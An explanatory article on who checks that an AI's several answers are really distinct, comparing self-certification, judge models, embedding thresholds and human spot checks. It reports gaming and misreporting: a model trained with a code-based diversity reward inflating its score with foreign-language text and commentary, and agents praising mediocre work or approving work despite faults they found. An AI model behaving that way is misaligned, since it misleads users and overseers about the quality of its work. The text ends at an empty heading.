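# Who checks that an AI's several answers are really different: self-certification, judge models, embedding thresholds and human spot checks

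## What a distinctness clause asks for, and why someone must check it

People often ask an AI system for several outputs at once, such as ten product names or three proofs of a theorem. The request usually includes a distinctness clause, which says that the outputs must differ from one another. A language model can return the right number of outputs and still violate this clause, because two of them may be the same thing in different words. A person or a program has to check whether this has happened.

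Suppose a teacher asks for five different examples of a fair division problem to use in class. (A fair division problem is about splitting something among several people so that each of them regards the result as fair.) The model returns this list:

1. Ana and Ben share a cake that is half chocolate and half vanilla. Ana likes the chocolate half twice as much as the vanilla half. She cuts off part of the chocolate as one piece, and Ben chooses first. How much should she cut off so that she values both pieces equally?
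2. Three flatmates pay £1,500 a month for a flat with rooms of different sizes. Who takes which room, and at what rent?
3. Two sisters inherit a piano, a car and a painting. How can they share them without selling anything?
4. Chloe and Dev share a cake that is half chocolate and half vanilla. Chloe likes the chocolate half three times as much as the vanilla half. She cuts off part of the chocolate as one piece, and Dev chooses first. How much should she cut off so that she values both pieces equally?
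5. Four farms lie along a new road, and the farm at the far end uses all of it. How should they split the cost?

The cake problem appears twice among the five. Ana should cut off three quarters of the chocolate and Chloe two thirds, but a pupil who has solved one problem can solve the other by changing a single number. A teacher who wanted five ideas about fairness has received four, while one who wanted parallel exercises, so that neighbours cannot copy from each other, might be content with all five. Whether the problems count as "different" depends on the criterion behind the clause.

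The generator is the model that produces the outputs, and the verifier is the person or system that decides whether they satisfy the clause. Two outputs are a duplicate pair if they count as the same under the clause's criterion, however they are worded. A verifier can make two kinds of error. If it passes the two cake problems as distinct, that is a missed duplicate, and the teacher is one example short in class. If it reports the flatmates and the sisters as a duplicate pair because both problems involve handing out things that can't be cut up, that is a false alarm, and the teacher discards a good example and asks for another.

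Duplicates of the cake kind turn up in practice. *R-Diverse* (2026), a paper on models that train on questions they generate, contains three questions that ask for the smallest number n such that n, n+1 and n+2 are divisible by three given numbers. The numbers are 3, 4 and 5 in one question, 5, 7 and 11 in another, and 3, 5 and 7 in the last. The same theorem solves all three, and a program that solved one would solve the others if its constants were changed.

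Some distinctness clauses state what counts as different. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) includes a prompt that asks for exactly three solutions to a mathematics problem, each by a "distinctly different" method, and gives algebraic, geometric and combinatorial solutions as an example. A second prompt asks for three solutions that share one method and differ only in presentation. Solutions that fully satisfy the second prompt would count as duplicates under the first. The first prompt also tells the model to leave out any commentary about diversity, so the answer doesn't state whether the three solutions meet the clause.

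### Difference is a matter of pairs

A verifier can judge whether a problem is solvable by looking at that problem alone, but has to compare it with the other outputs to judge whether it is different. To establish that a whole set of n outputs is distinct, the verifier has to rule out a duplicate in every pair. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each output pairs with n − 1 others and this counts every pair twice.

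The teacher's five examples form 10 pairs, ten outputs form 45, and a hundred form 4,950. Going from ten outputs to a hundred therefore multiplies the number of comparisons by 110. If one pair in a hundred is a duplicate, a set of ten outputs contains about half a duplicate pair on average, and a set of a hundred contains about fifty. A generator that looks reliable in short lists may therefore fail badly in long ones, even if its rate of duplicates per pair stays the same.

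### One list or independent samples

A user can get several outputs from a model in two main ways, and the clause works differently in each. The teacher above received one list, which the model wrote in a single context (the text a model can see during one call). She could instead have sent the same request for one example in five fresh conversations, which would have given her five independent samples.

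Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, express the distinction in terms of probabilities. With independent samples, the model draws every output y from the same distribution p(y | c), where c is the prompt. In a list, it draws the k-th output from p(y | c, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁), so all the earlier outputs can influence it. The same holds for what the paper calls iterative sampling, in which a user requests one output at a time and pastes the earlier ones into each new prompt.

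A model can follow the clause only if it sees the earlier outputs. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) points out that list prompting keeps earlier responses in context, so the model can avoid repeating them. In five separate calls, the model can't see the other examples it is told to differ from.

The measurements fit this account. Troshin and colleagues had five versions of the Qwen3 model solve school mathematics problems, reduced each solution to its arithmetic steps, and computed the share of unique steps in each set of solutions. The share was 31–48% for independent samples, 56–65% for lists and 56–80% for iterative sampling. The list figures probably overstate the method's advantage slightly, because lists contained only two to four usable solutions, compared with four to five for independent sampling, and a smaller set has less room for repetition. Iterative sampling produced sets of about the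 same size as independent sampling and still had a higher share of unique steps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also reports far more varied answers from sequential generation than from parallel calls.

In a list, though, early ideas constrain later ones. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, call this fixation, a term from the psychology of creativity. If a list of fitness products opens with a smart device that tracks progress, many of the following ideas may also combine a sensor with some form of feedback. Fresh sessions produce similar ideas for a different reason. A hundred people have different knowledge to draw on, whereas a hundred sessions of one model all draw on the same pool and tend towards its most typical ideas. A verifier should therefore expect variations on an early theme within a list, and repeats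 of the model's most typical ideas across fresh sessions.

### How often models repeat themselves

The best-known measurement concerns independent samples. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, and selected 100 of them to test. Typical requests were for a metaphor involving time or a motto for a social media page about success. Three people judged each request, and for 89% of the requests a majority agreed that several answers would be similarly valid. More than 70 models then answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow considerable randomness. The paper received a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026).

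Jiang and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. They scored every pair of answers by cosine similarity, which is near 1 when the embedding model represents two texts as alike. Fifty answers form 1,225 pairs, and a model's score on a request is the average over those pairs. For the 25 models in the main paper, this average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Pairs of answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Across the full set of models, the share above 0.8 was about 70%, but it was 20% for a very small Qwen2 model and 92% for qwen-max, one of the larger commercial models.

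Switching models added only limited variety, since the average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, shared whole phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case.

Researchers dispute how much of this is real repetition. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic, length and tone even when their ideas differ. From the original answers, they took pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs had similarity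 scores above roughly 0.7, and 20–32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were still more similar than this comparison group, but a score of 0.8 does not by itself show that two answers are duplicates. Neither team measured how similar human answers to the same requests would be.

The critique nonetheless contains stronger evidence of repetition than the similarity scores do. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, most of them newer than those in the original study, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, so two randomly chosen answers would both use it about 65% of the time. Time is an unusually narrow topic, but across all twelve topics, the most common idea still accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model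 could classify. Average similarity within one model was 0.805, so the original finding persisted in newer models.

None of these models had received a distinctness clause. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking for variety would solve the problem, using material close to the teacher's request. They compared 1,477 practice problems from a school mathematics curriculum with problems that six models wrote for the same units. Without a request for variety, the average embedding similarity among a model's problems was 41–112% higher than among the human ones. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, since each of their problems came from a separate call, while curriculum writers presumably know what they have already written. The gap persisted when Tan and colleagues replaced names and numbers with placeholders, which they did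 because changing Ana to Chloe or two to three can make a set look more varied than it is.

They then asked for 20 responses at once that "represent diverse instructional values", which is a distinctness clause. Variation increased, but largely in surface features. The range of tasks for pupils, such as computing a value, building a graph or finding the mistake in someone's reasoning, did not broaden. Schaeffer and colleagues saw something similar when they asked for original metaphors that avoid clichés. The embeddings spread out and the most common idea appeared less often, but the number of different ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount. A clause can change the wording of the outputs more than their substance, and a reader who notices the new wording may conclude that the clause worked.

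### Four possible verifiers

The obvious check, reading every answer, becomes difficult sooner than people expect. Participants in *Beyond One Output* (2026) routinely sampled five to ten outputs to get a feel for what a model would produce, but they found that much text overwhelming and had trouble seeing what the outputs shared and what was unique to each. One participant, who was building a panel of simulated scientific experts, worried about having created the same expert several times, in which case, "why not just make one?" Duplicates stay in unless someone is responsible for checking for them.

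A task specification can give the job to any of four verifiers:

- The generator itself can declare, in the same context in which it wrote the outputs, that they are distinct. This is self-certification, and it needs no further call to a model.
- A judge model can decide. This is a model that someone calls separately, in a fresh context, to compare the outputs. It may be a general language model with suitable instructions or a classifier trained for the purpose, like the one in the benchmark NoveltyBench.
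- A program can compute the similarity of every pair of embeddings and count a pair as a duplicate when its score lies above a fixed value, the similarity threshold.
- A person can examine a sample of the outputs, which is a spot check. Someone has to choose how large the sample is, and duplicates outside it go unseen.

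## Which verifier each kind of clause presupposes

Most distinctness clauses don't name a verifier, but their wording usually narrows the choice. A few lines of code can find a repeated name in a list of ten, but they can't tell whether two proofs use the same method. Three questions help to work out which verifier a clause presupposes:

- What fact would settle a dispute about whether two outputs are the same?
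- Who can observe that fact?
- Does the clause cover every pair of outputs, or only a rate of duplicates?

Whether the two cake problems in the teacher's list count as different, and who can check, depends on what she wants. If she wants new ideas, they count as the same because one method solves both, which anyone who works through them can see. If she wants parallel exercises, they only need different answers, which a program could confirm from an answer key. The scope may change too, since she needs all five ideas to be different but could accept a few repeats among thirty exercises for a class and seat those pupils apart.

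"Make sure they are different" answers none of the three questions. It specifies no verifier, so the generator decides what counts as different and whether its outputs comply. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) used a clause of this kind, adding "Generate 10 different responses" to prompts such as "Write a short article about a well-known physicist." Ten articles about Einstein in ten styles would arguably satisfy that request. In another condition, the user asked nine times in the same conversation for "a different person", which specifies what has to change.

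Kirsten and colleagues compared both conditions with ten independent samples, using ten models and 36 prompts. Compared with the independent samples, the median model produced 51 more unique names across all prompts with the single request and 83 more with the repeated requests. The clearer wording and spreading the answers over ten turns may each explain part of the gap, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

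### Code for some constraints, a judge model for others

Researchers who test how well models follow instructions also break each instruction into separate constraints and choose a verifier for each one. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks in which a language model rates the responses from those that rely on code. IFEval, a widely used code-based benchmark, covers constraints on length, keywords and output format.

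Other benchmarks use both code and judge models. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), functions check formatting, vocabulary and syntax, while GPT-4o-mini judges semantic, business and legal constraints one at a time. The judge's agreement with human annotators was 0.82. In *AGENTIF* (2025), Qi, Peng and colleagues assigned each of 8,415 constraints to code, a judge model or both. For example, to check that an abstract has at least 100 words, a model finds the abstract, then code counts its words. GPT-4o proposed a method for each constraint, and people reviewed its choices.

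Distinctness clauses often need both a model and code to check them. If a user asks for ten articles about different physicists, a model has to identify the subject of each article before code can compare the names.

In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) measured how much it matters which verifier checks which kind of constraint. They classed length, format and keyword constraints as "hard" and style and content constraints as "soft". For each test item, the verifier had to pick which of two responses better followed an instruction.

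| Verifier | Accuracy on hard constraints | Accuracy on soft constraints | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Judge model only (QwQ-32B) | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Code for hard, judge model for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Several of these figures are below the 50% that guessing would give, presumably because a verifier earned no credit when it rated both responses equally. The ranking is still clear. The judge model did particularly badly on keywords and length, which Peng and colleagues attribute to language models' difficulty with counting. A specification can run into the same problem when it gives a judge model a job that suits a program. For example, a judge model may overlook a name repeated at positions 8 and 173 in a list of 200, which a program that compares the strings will find.

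The opposite mistake is to have a program check a criterion that depends on meaning. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on competition mathematics and rewarded them for solutions that were both correct and varied. In one version, code measured variety as the share of a solution's four-word sequences that appeared in no other solution to the same problem. The model often raised this score by writing passages in another language or commenting on how hard the problem was, because the code counted such text as new even when the mathematics was the same.

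Accuracy also fell. After this training, the smaller of the two models solved 22.5% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 23.4% after training without any reward for variety and 26.9% when a classifier trained to recognise equivalent solutions measured the variety instead. A single request doesn't train the model, so it creates less pressure of this kind. But a system that regenerates outputs until they pass a check can run into a similar problem, because it selects for whatever passes.

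Peng and colleagues send every constraint other than length, format and keywords to a judge model. Applied strictly, their rule would send all distinctness clauses to the judge, including "none repeated". It makes more sense to choose the verifier by the fact that would settle a dispute, since code can detect repeated strings but generally not repeated ideas.

### Names and similarity scores

A program can check "ten names, none repeated" by storing each name as it reads the list and checking whether the next one is already stored. Ten lookups cover all 45 pairs, so the program can establish that the whole list complies.

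One person's name can be written in several ways. Kirsten and colleagues used string matching and a judge model to merge variants such as "Tim Berners-Lee" and "Sir Timothy Berners Lee". Simpler rules can cause false alarms. For example, a program that compares only surnames would report Johann Sebastian Bach and his son Carl Philipp Emanuel as duplicates. The clause should therefore specify whether it is about people or spellings, since someone choosing a baby's name may well want to see both Catherine and Katherine.

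A program can check "no two above 0.8 similarity" by calculating a score for every pair, but the score depends on the embedding model. A different model, or a later version of the same one, may put the same pair on the other side of 0.8. The clause therefore presupposes a particular model and version, which the parties need to keep using for as long as they rely on the clause. They should also agree on which text to compare, since a heading that all the outputs share can raise every score.

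Even then, a pair's score shows only whether the pair exceeds the threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas can also score above 0.8. A program applying this clause would correctly reject such pairs, but a user who wanted different ideas would lose good answers.

### Proofs by different methods

To check a clause asking for "three proofs by different methods", the parties need to know whether two proofs rest on the same argument. Mathematicians often agree about this in practice but have no general definition of when two proofs are the same. David Hilbert considered adding a related problem to his 1900 list of open problems. In a note quoted in *Proof identity for mere mortals* (2014), he wrote that anyone with two proofs of a theorem must continue until they have derived each from the other, or until it is evident which different conditions and aids the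 proofs use. The note is mainly about finding the simplest proof, but *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) argues that this passage poses the separate problem of how to tell whether two proofs are essentially the same.

*Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs* gives two trivial answers to the question of when two proofs are the same. One is that they are the same whenever they prove the same formula, in which case nobody could ever supply three different proofs of one theorem. The other is that they are the same only when their texts are identical, which would let a model supply three by changing a few words. In 1971 the logician Dag Prawitz proposed a rule between these two. His method simplifies each proof to a normal form by removing detours, such as a lemma that is proved and then used only once, and treats two proofs as the same if their normal forms match.

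In *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, Nikolaou (2026) tested these ideas on formal proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid's proof multiplies all the primes in a supposedly complete list, adds 1, and shows that the result has a prime factor missing from the list. Nikolaou compared it with a reorganised version of itself, a related proof by Goldbach that uses a different sequence of numbers, and a proof by Furstenberg that uses topology. A measure based on the proofs' written structure gave Euclid's proof a similarity of 0.512 to its reorganised version, 0.500 to Goldbach's proof and 0.514 to Furstenberg's, so it couldn't distinguish a rewrite from a new argument.

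Normal forms correctly identified the reorganised version as the same proof, but they didn't work as well in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Nikolaou wrote 19 Lean proofs of three theorems, and the normal forms of differently written versions of one argument never matched. Lean's own equality test doesn't help, because it treats all proofs of a theorem as equal. Lean can therefore confirm that three proofs are valid, but not that they use different methods.

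The best measure in the Lean study compared the definitions and theorems on which each proof depends, directly or indirectly. It ranked the proofs in the expected order for all three theorems. But Nikolaou chose that order without collecting ratings from other mathematicians, and suggests doing so as the next step. For now, expert judgment is still the reference for testing any automatic measure.

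A judge model can replace the expert if it has a list of known methods. Kirsten and colleagues chose nine mathematical problems with several documented solutions and gave GPT-5 the solutions to each. GPT-5 assigned every new proof to one of the documented approaches, or gave it a descriptive name if none fitted. Two proofs with the same label counted as using the same strategy, so ten proofs needed ten classifications instead of 45 pairwise comparisons. Two of the researchers labelled 100 of the study's outputs by hand, half of them proofs, and their final labels matched the judge's in all 100 cases.

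That result is encouraging for well-known theorems but less informative about approaches missing from the list, because a judge could give one unfamiliar method two different names. Kirsten and colleagues also told GPT-5 to ignore whether a proof was correct, so a user who needs valid proofs has to check validity separately.

The judge's instructions also determine how finely it separates methods. Li and colleagues asked a judge whether two solutions used different strategies, and told it to answer yes even if the general approach was the same, as long as crucial intermediate steps differed. A teacher who wants one algebraic proof and one geometric proof would consider some of those pairs duplicates. It helps if the clause includes an example of two proofs that are too similar.

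### What a reader would gain

"A reader of one would still gain from the other" is close to the definition of functional equivalence that *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses. Whether two outputs satisfy this clause depends on the reader. The user can check by reading both, and two users may reach different conclusions. A pupil who needs practice would gain from the second cake problem, while a teacher looking for a new idea would not.

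A judge model can only predict this gain, so its predictions have to be compared with people's judgements. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on 1,000 pairs that Zhang and colleagues had labelled, and it agreed with the human labels on 78% of 100 other pairs. GPT-4o and o1-mini, two general models from 2024, did worse even with detailed instructions. Newer models may do better, and a test with 100 pairs can't detect small differences. The labels came from the team that built the benchmark, so the classifier learned what those researchers would find useful. A specification for a different audience would need pairs labelled by that audience.

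### Why difference is easier to prove than sameness

The clause "programs that behave differently" is easy to check by running the programs. One input for which two programs give different outputs is enough to prove that they behave differently. Passing the same tests doesn't prove that they behave alike, because they may differ on an input that nobody tried.

Suppose a model writes two programs that test whether an odd number n is prime. The first tries every possible divisor, and the second checks whether n divides 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1. They give the same answer for all 169 odd numbers from 3 to 339. At 341, which is 11 × 31, the first program correctly reports that it isn't prime, but the second reports that it is. A verifier that stopped at 339 might have discarded one program as a duplicate.

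It is sometimes possible to prove that two programs do the same thing. A function of three yes-or-no values has only eight possible inputs, so a verifier can compare two such functions on all of them, and a mathematician can prove that some larger programs are equivalent. But no procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, a standard result in the theory of computation.

Running the programs can quickly show that they are different. Ten programs form 45 pairs, but if they give ten different outputs for one input, ten runs are enough to show that every pair differs. If two programs give the same output for every tested input, the verifier can report only that it found no difference in that number of tests. The clause should therefore define when two programs count as duplicates, for example when they agree on 1,000 specified inputs. It should also fix any random numbers the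 programs use, because otherwise two runs of the same program may give different outputs.

In Nikolaou's study, agreement between two proofs depended on a small programming choice. His formal proofs can run like programs, taking a finite list of primes and returning a prime missing from it. For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, both Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs return 211, while Goldbach's returns 17. Nikolaou ran them on all 1,024 lists that can be made from the first ten primes, and Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs agreed every time. When he changed one step in the program for Furstenberg's proof to pick the second suitable number instead of the first, the two proofs disagreed on every list.

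The example also shows why behaviour is the wrong criterion for "different methods". Before the change, a verifier that compared only outputs would have treated Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs as duplicates, although one is arithmetical and the other topological. Some mathematicians regard Furstenberg's proof as Euclid's restated in topological terms, so even experts may disagree about this pair.

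### Every pair, a rate, or the whole record

"No two alike" is a claim about every pair in a set, so a verifier has to check all the pairs to establish it. A person who reads only a sample can refute the claim by finding one duplicate pair, but finding none doesn't prove it, because the remaining pairs may include a duplicate. Someone who reads 20 of 100 outputs and compares them all with one another has checked 190 of the 4,950 pairs, or less than 4%.

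A clause such as "at most 5% duplicates" tolerates some failures, so a random sample can estimate the rate, with a margin of error that depends mainly on the sample's size. The verifier still needs a usable criterion for what makes two outputs duplicates.

A clause that limits duplicates to 5% also has to specify whether that means 5% of outputs or 5% of pairs of outputs. Suppose a list of 100 names contains one name 21 times and 79 other names once each. Twenty of the 100 entries are superfluous, so the list fails badly if the limit applies to outputs. The repeated name forms 210 duplicate pairs, only 4.2% of the 4,950 pairs, so the list passes if the limit applies to pairs. The choice also affects sampling. The verifier can estimate the rate among pairs by drawing pairs at random, but to estimate the share of superfluous outputs, it has to compare each sampled output with the whole set,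 since the matching output may lie outside the sample.

A clause such as "different from everything delivered before" has to be checked against the record of earlier deliveries. A generator in a fresh conversation doesn't have that record, and neither does a judge model or a person unless someone supplies it. The number of comparisons grows with the record. If a user has already received 990 outputs and asks for ten more, checking every pair takes 9,900 new-to-old comparisons, plus 45 among the new outputs. The parties also need to agree on what "delivered" covers, such as whether it includes rejected drafts or outputs sent to a colleague.

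Giving the generator a record of its earlier answers doesn't make it a reliable verifier. In one part of their experiment, Kirsten and colleagues started a new conversation for each answer, listed the people the model had already named, and told it to choose someone else. In 22% of rounds, the model failed to add a new name. Usually it repeated someone on the list; in the other failures, the software that extracted the names found nobody. The failure rate ranged from 5% for Gemini 3 to 42% for Qwen 3. The researchers could detect the repeats because they kept the list outside the model and compared each new name with it.

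### The eight wordings compared

The table applies the three questions to each wording. The third column gives the verifier that can observe the deciding fact, or that decides by default when the clause doesn't state one.

| Clause | Fact that would settle a dispute | Verifier it presupposes | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Make sure they are different" | Not stated | The generator, by default | Not stated |
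| "Ten names, none repeated" | The same name occurs twice once spellings are normalised | A program | Every pair |
| "No two above 0.8 similarity" | The pair's score under one embedding model and version | A program that uses that model | Every pair |
| "Three proofs by different methods" | Two proofs rest on the same argument | An expert, or a judge model with a list of known methods | Every pair |
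| "A reader of one would still gain from the other" | The second output gives the intended reader something new | The user, or a judge model tuned on human labels | Every pair |
| "Programs that behave differently" | An input for which the outputs differ | A program that runs them | Every pair |
| "At most 5% duplicates" | The share of duplicates under a stated criterion | Anyone who can apply that criterion to a random sample | A rate |
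| "Different from everything delivered before" | A match between a new output and an earlier one | A verifier with access to the record | Every new output against every earlier one |

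## Self-certification by the generating model

Self-certification is the default when a clause names no verifier. It can take four forms, from weakest to strongest: the model delivers the list without comment, states that the items differ, labels each item with what makes it different, or compares its draft items and revises any that are too close. The stronger forms produce more material that someone else can check.

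### Delivering the list

When a model returns ten items without comment, the user has to take the list itself as a claim that the items differ. How far the user can trust that claim depends on how often models ignore the instruction to make the items different, and Kirsten and colleagues provide the fullest measurements of this. They tested ten models, ranging from Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on two sets of tasks. The first set was the 36 prompts about well-known people, which combined six professions with six formats, such as a poem or a quotation. The second was nine mathematical problems that called for a proof.

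For the prompts about people, the researchers asked in four ways and compared the results after ten answers. They counted a name only if the person was real and well known in the right profession.

| Way of asking | What the model can see of its earlier answers | Median gain in names per model over independent samples | Different names from all ten models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent samples | Nothing | – | 227 |
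| One request for ten different responses | Everything earlier in the same answer | 51 | 345 |
| Nine follow-up requests for "a different person" | The whole conversation | 83 | 511 |
| New conversations with a list of people to avoid | The names only | 85 | 275 |

Ten independent samples gave between 1.9 valid names per prompt (Gemini 3) and 4.0 (Qwen 2.5). All 100 of Llama 4's short articles about a physicist were about Stephen Hawking. For the proofs, the researchers collected only independent samples, ten per problem. When asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes, models kept giving Euclid's proof, although Wikipedia lists twelve proofs. These prompts didn't ask for different answers, so the repetition didn't break any instruction.

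The other three ways of asking did contain one. Models averaged 8.2 valid names in ten answers with follow-up requests and 7.8 with a list of people to avoid. Some of the shortfall came from invalid answers, such as Qwen 2.5 quoting Aristotle as a woman philosopher. Most models produced fewer names when asked for ten responses in a single request. GPT-5.2, for example, gave 96 names across all the prompts that way, compared with 124 with follow-ups and 133 with exclusion lists.

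The ranking is different in the last column of the table. With exclusion lists, the ten models together named fewer different people than with the single request, because the lists pushed them towards the same less famous people. A user who combines answers from several models can therefore get many repeats even if each model obeys its own exclusion list.

The exclusion-list test ran for 100 rounds per prompt. In 17% of these rounds, the model named an excluded person again, which accounts for most of the 22% failure rate mentioned earlier. Failures became much more frequent in later rounds, when the list was longer.

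These figures measure how often models failed to comply, not how accurately they can check their own answers. Nobody asked the models whether a name was already on the list, and a model that had just written a second poem about Einstein might have answered correctly. But the prompt listed the excluded names, and matching names is about the easiest test of distinctness. If models break even this rule, the fact that a model delivers ten ideas or ten proofs without comment is weak evidence that they differ.

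### Adding a statement

A model's explicit statement that its answers differ is weaker evidence than it seems. Language models write from beginning to end, so a model that opens a list with "Here are five different examples" has not yet written any of them. Unless it has already drafted the list in hidden reasoning, the line can only repeat the request. A statement at the end can depend on the items above it, but it is also a conventional way to finish such an answer, whether or not the items differ.

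A model's statement that its answers are distinct is informative only if the model withholds it from lists with duplicates. Suppose that 60 of 100 lists contain no duplicates, and that the model declares 59 of these distinct, along with 38 of the 40 faulty ones. Then 59 of the 97 lists declared distinct really are, or 61%. A user who assumed that every list was distinct would be right 60% of the time. If the model instead reported duplicates in 30 of the 40 faulty lists, the share of declared lists that are really distinct would rise to 59 out of 69, or 86%.

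It is not known how often models miss duplicates in lists they have just written, or wrongly flag distinct answers as duplicates. A brief search of papers from June 2025 onwards found no direct test of this. A test would be simple to set up. People would mark the duplicate pairs in a few hundred generated lists, the model would name the duplicates in the same conversation, and researchers would count the missed duplicates and false alarms. For now, the closest evidence comes from studies of models reviewing the quality or correctness of their own work.

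Anthropic describes one such case in an engineering post from March 2026. A developer there had the company's Claude models work as agents, using software tools on long tasks to design web pages and build whole applications. When the developer asked agents to evaluate their own work, they tended to praise it confidently, even when a person would have found it obviously mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test can settle whether a layout is original or generic. Often, no test can settle whether two ideas are really different either.

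The developer then gave the evaluation to a separate agent, which helped, but this agent was also lenient towards the work of language models. In early runs it identified real faults, argued that they weren't serious and approved the work anyway. The developer had to spend several rounds reading its logs, finding verdicts that seemed wrong and rewriting its instructions. The developer still favours separation, because making a standalone evaluator sceptical is much easier than making a generator critical of its own work. This is one developer's experience, reported without error rates, and it concerns the quality of the work rather than whether several answers are different.

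Asking the model to check again may not help either. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song scored each review by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct. One review in the original session scored 27.1%, a second review in that session scored 21.7%, and a review in a fresh session scored 28.6%. The second review produced more false reports, and only 21% of its reports matched a planted error, compared with 26% for a single review.

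The fresh session was significantly better than the repeated review but not significantly better than the single one, so the experiment doesn't establish that a fresh session beats an ordinary self-check. The evidence is also weak in other ways. Song worked alone, the results varied considerably between runs, and he excluded one run whose records he couldn't verify. The model hadn't made the planted errors itself, and none of them was a duplicate. Still, no kind of review found more than about 28% of the errors, which is a poor basis for trusting a one-line assurance.

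### Labelling each item

If the model labels each item with what makes it different, the user no longer has to rely on the model's verdict. Suppose the teacher from the first section asks for a short label of this kind on each fair division problem, and the second cake problem is labeled "Chloe likes chocolate three times as much as vanilla". This is true, and the model may have taken it as proof that the problem is new. The teacher can see at once that the only difference given is a number, so she can reject the reason without solving either problem.

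The model might also attach a false label, such as "the two people take turns to choose" on a problem in which one person cuts and the other chooses. The teacher can catch this by comparing the label with its own problem. Ten labelled problems need ten of these checks, plus 45 comparisons between short phrases, which she can make by scanning a column. Without labels, she would have to compare the full text of 45 pairs. The labels save work even if the model's opinion of its own list is worthless, because each one is specific enough for her to test.

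Kirsten and colleagues had to produce their labels afterwards, using GPT-4o to extract the main person from every article, poem and story before they could count repeats. Two texts by Gemini 3 had the headings "The Father of Modern Chemistry: Antoine Lavoisier" and "The Man Who Relabeled the World: Antoine Lavoisier". Only the name shows that both texts have the same subject. A useful label therefore gives the feature that the clause is about, such as the person, the method of proof or the mechanism of a product, and leaves out anything meant to sound appealing.

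A fixed vocabulary makes labels easier to compare. To measure the variety of ideas for fitness products, Deng and colleagues labelled each idea by its area of fitness, the psychological need it met and the form of the product. A portable dumbbell set for holidays became "Strength & Muscle", "Convenience & Access" and "Traditional Equipment". With 9, 9 and 10 options for the three labels, 810 combinations were possible, and a program could count how many appeared. Even with fixed definitions, two models labelling the same ideas chose the same label only 77% of the time. Duplicate ideas may therefore still get different labels, and if the categories are broad, distinct ideas may share all three.

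Labels may also help a judge model. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) note in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* that language models often overlook mistakes unless told where they are, and that comparing several answers helps locate them. Their experiments used the older Gemini 1.5 and dealt with finding correct answers to mathematics and reasoning problems. If the same holds for detecting duplicates, a label would show the judge which feature of each item to compare.

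### Comparing and revising

The strongest form of self-certification includes a second pass in which the model compares its draft items and changes those that are too similar. Deng and colleagues tested this approach by prompting the model to list ten fitness products by short title only, review them and make them "bolder and more different", and then describe each in one sentence. They expected short titles to help because a fully written idea gives the model more text to imitate in the next one.

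GPT-4o produced 830 ideas in 83 sessions with this prompt, and they covered 152 of the possible combinations of labels. The same number of ideas from ordinary sessions covered 85, and ideas from people covered 196. Newer models also covered more combinations with the prompt. In slightly larger sets of ideas, the number rose from 68 to 144 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 63 to 135 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A similar procedure didn't help people, whose ideas covered 184 combinations.

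The revision may not have caused the gain. In the ordinary sessions, GPT-4o wrote one full idea at a time, whereas with the new prompt it wrote ten at once, starting with titles, and was told to make them different. Deng and colleagues isolated the revision better in another test, where GPT-4o rewrote ten finished ideas from an ordinary session to be bolder and more different. The number of combinations rose only from 85 to 103. Asking for variety before the ideas are written out seems to work much better than revising a finished list.

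Another problem with using the second pass as a check is that the user never sees the draft, the comparison or the changes, because the prompt told the model to return only the final list. GPT-4o doesn't reason in hidden text before it answers, which suggests that it wrote the final list directly and that the instruction to review worked as a strongly worded request for distinct answers. To get evidence of a comparison, a user can ask the model to show its draft, the pairs it considered too close and what it changed in each. The model could still invent this record, but the user can at least compare it with the final list.

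*Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) found that a system that refined every research idea in a pool ended up with more duplicates than one that refined a selected few. Refining everything puts effort into ideas that were already similar. The paper therefore recommends choosing a varied subset before refining it. Generating and ranking ideas without refining them produced no strong idea that wasn't a duplicate.

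A revised item has to be compared again with every other item on the list. If the model turns the second cake problem into one about sharing out rooms, the new problem no longer duplicates the first cake problem but may duplicate the one about flatmates. Changing one item in a list of ten requires nine new comparisons, and a model that makes its changes in a single pass may skip them.

### What the generator can and cannot see

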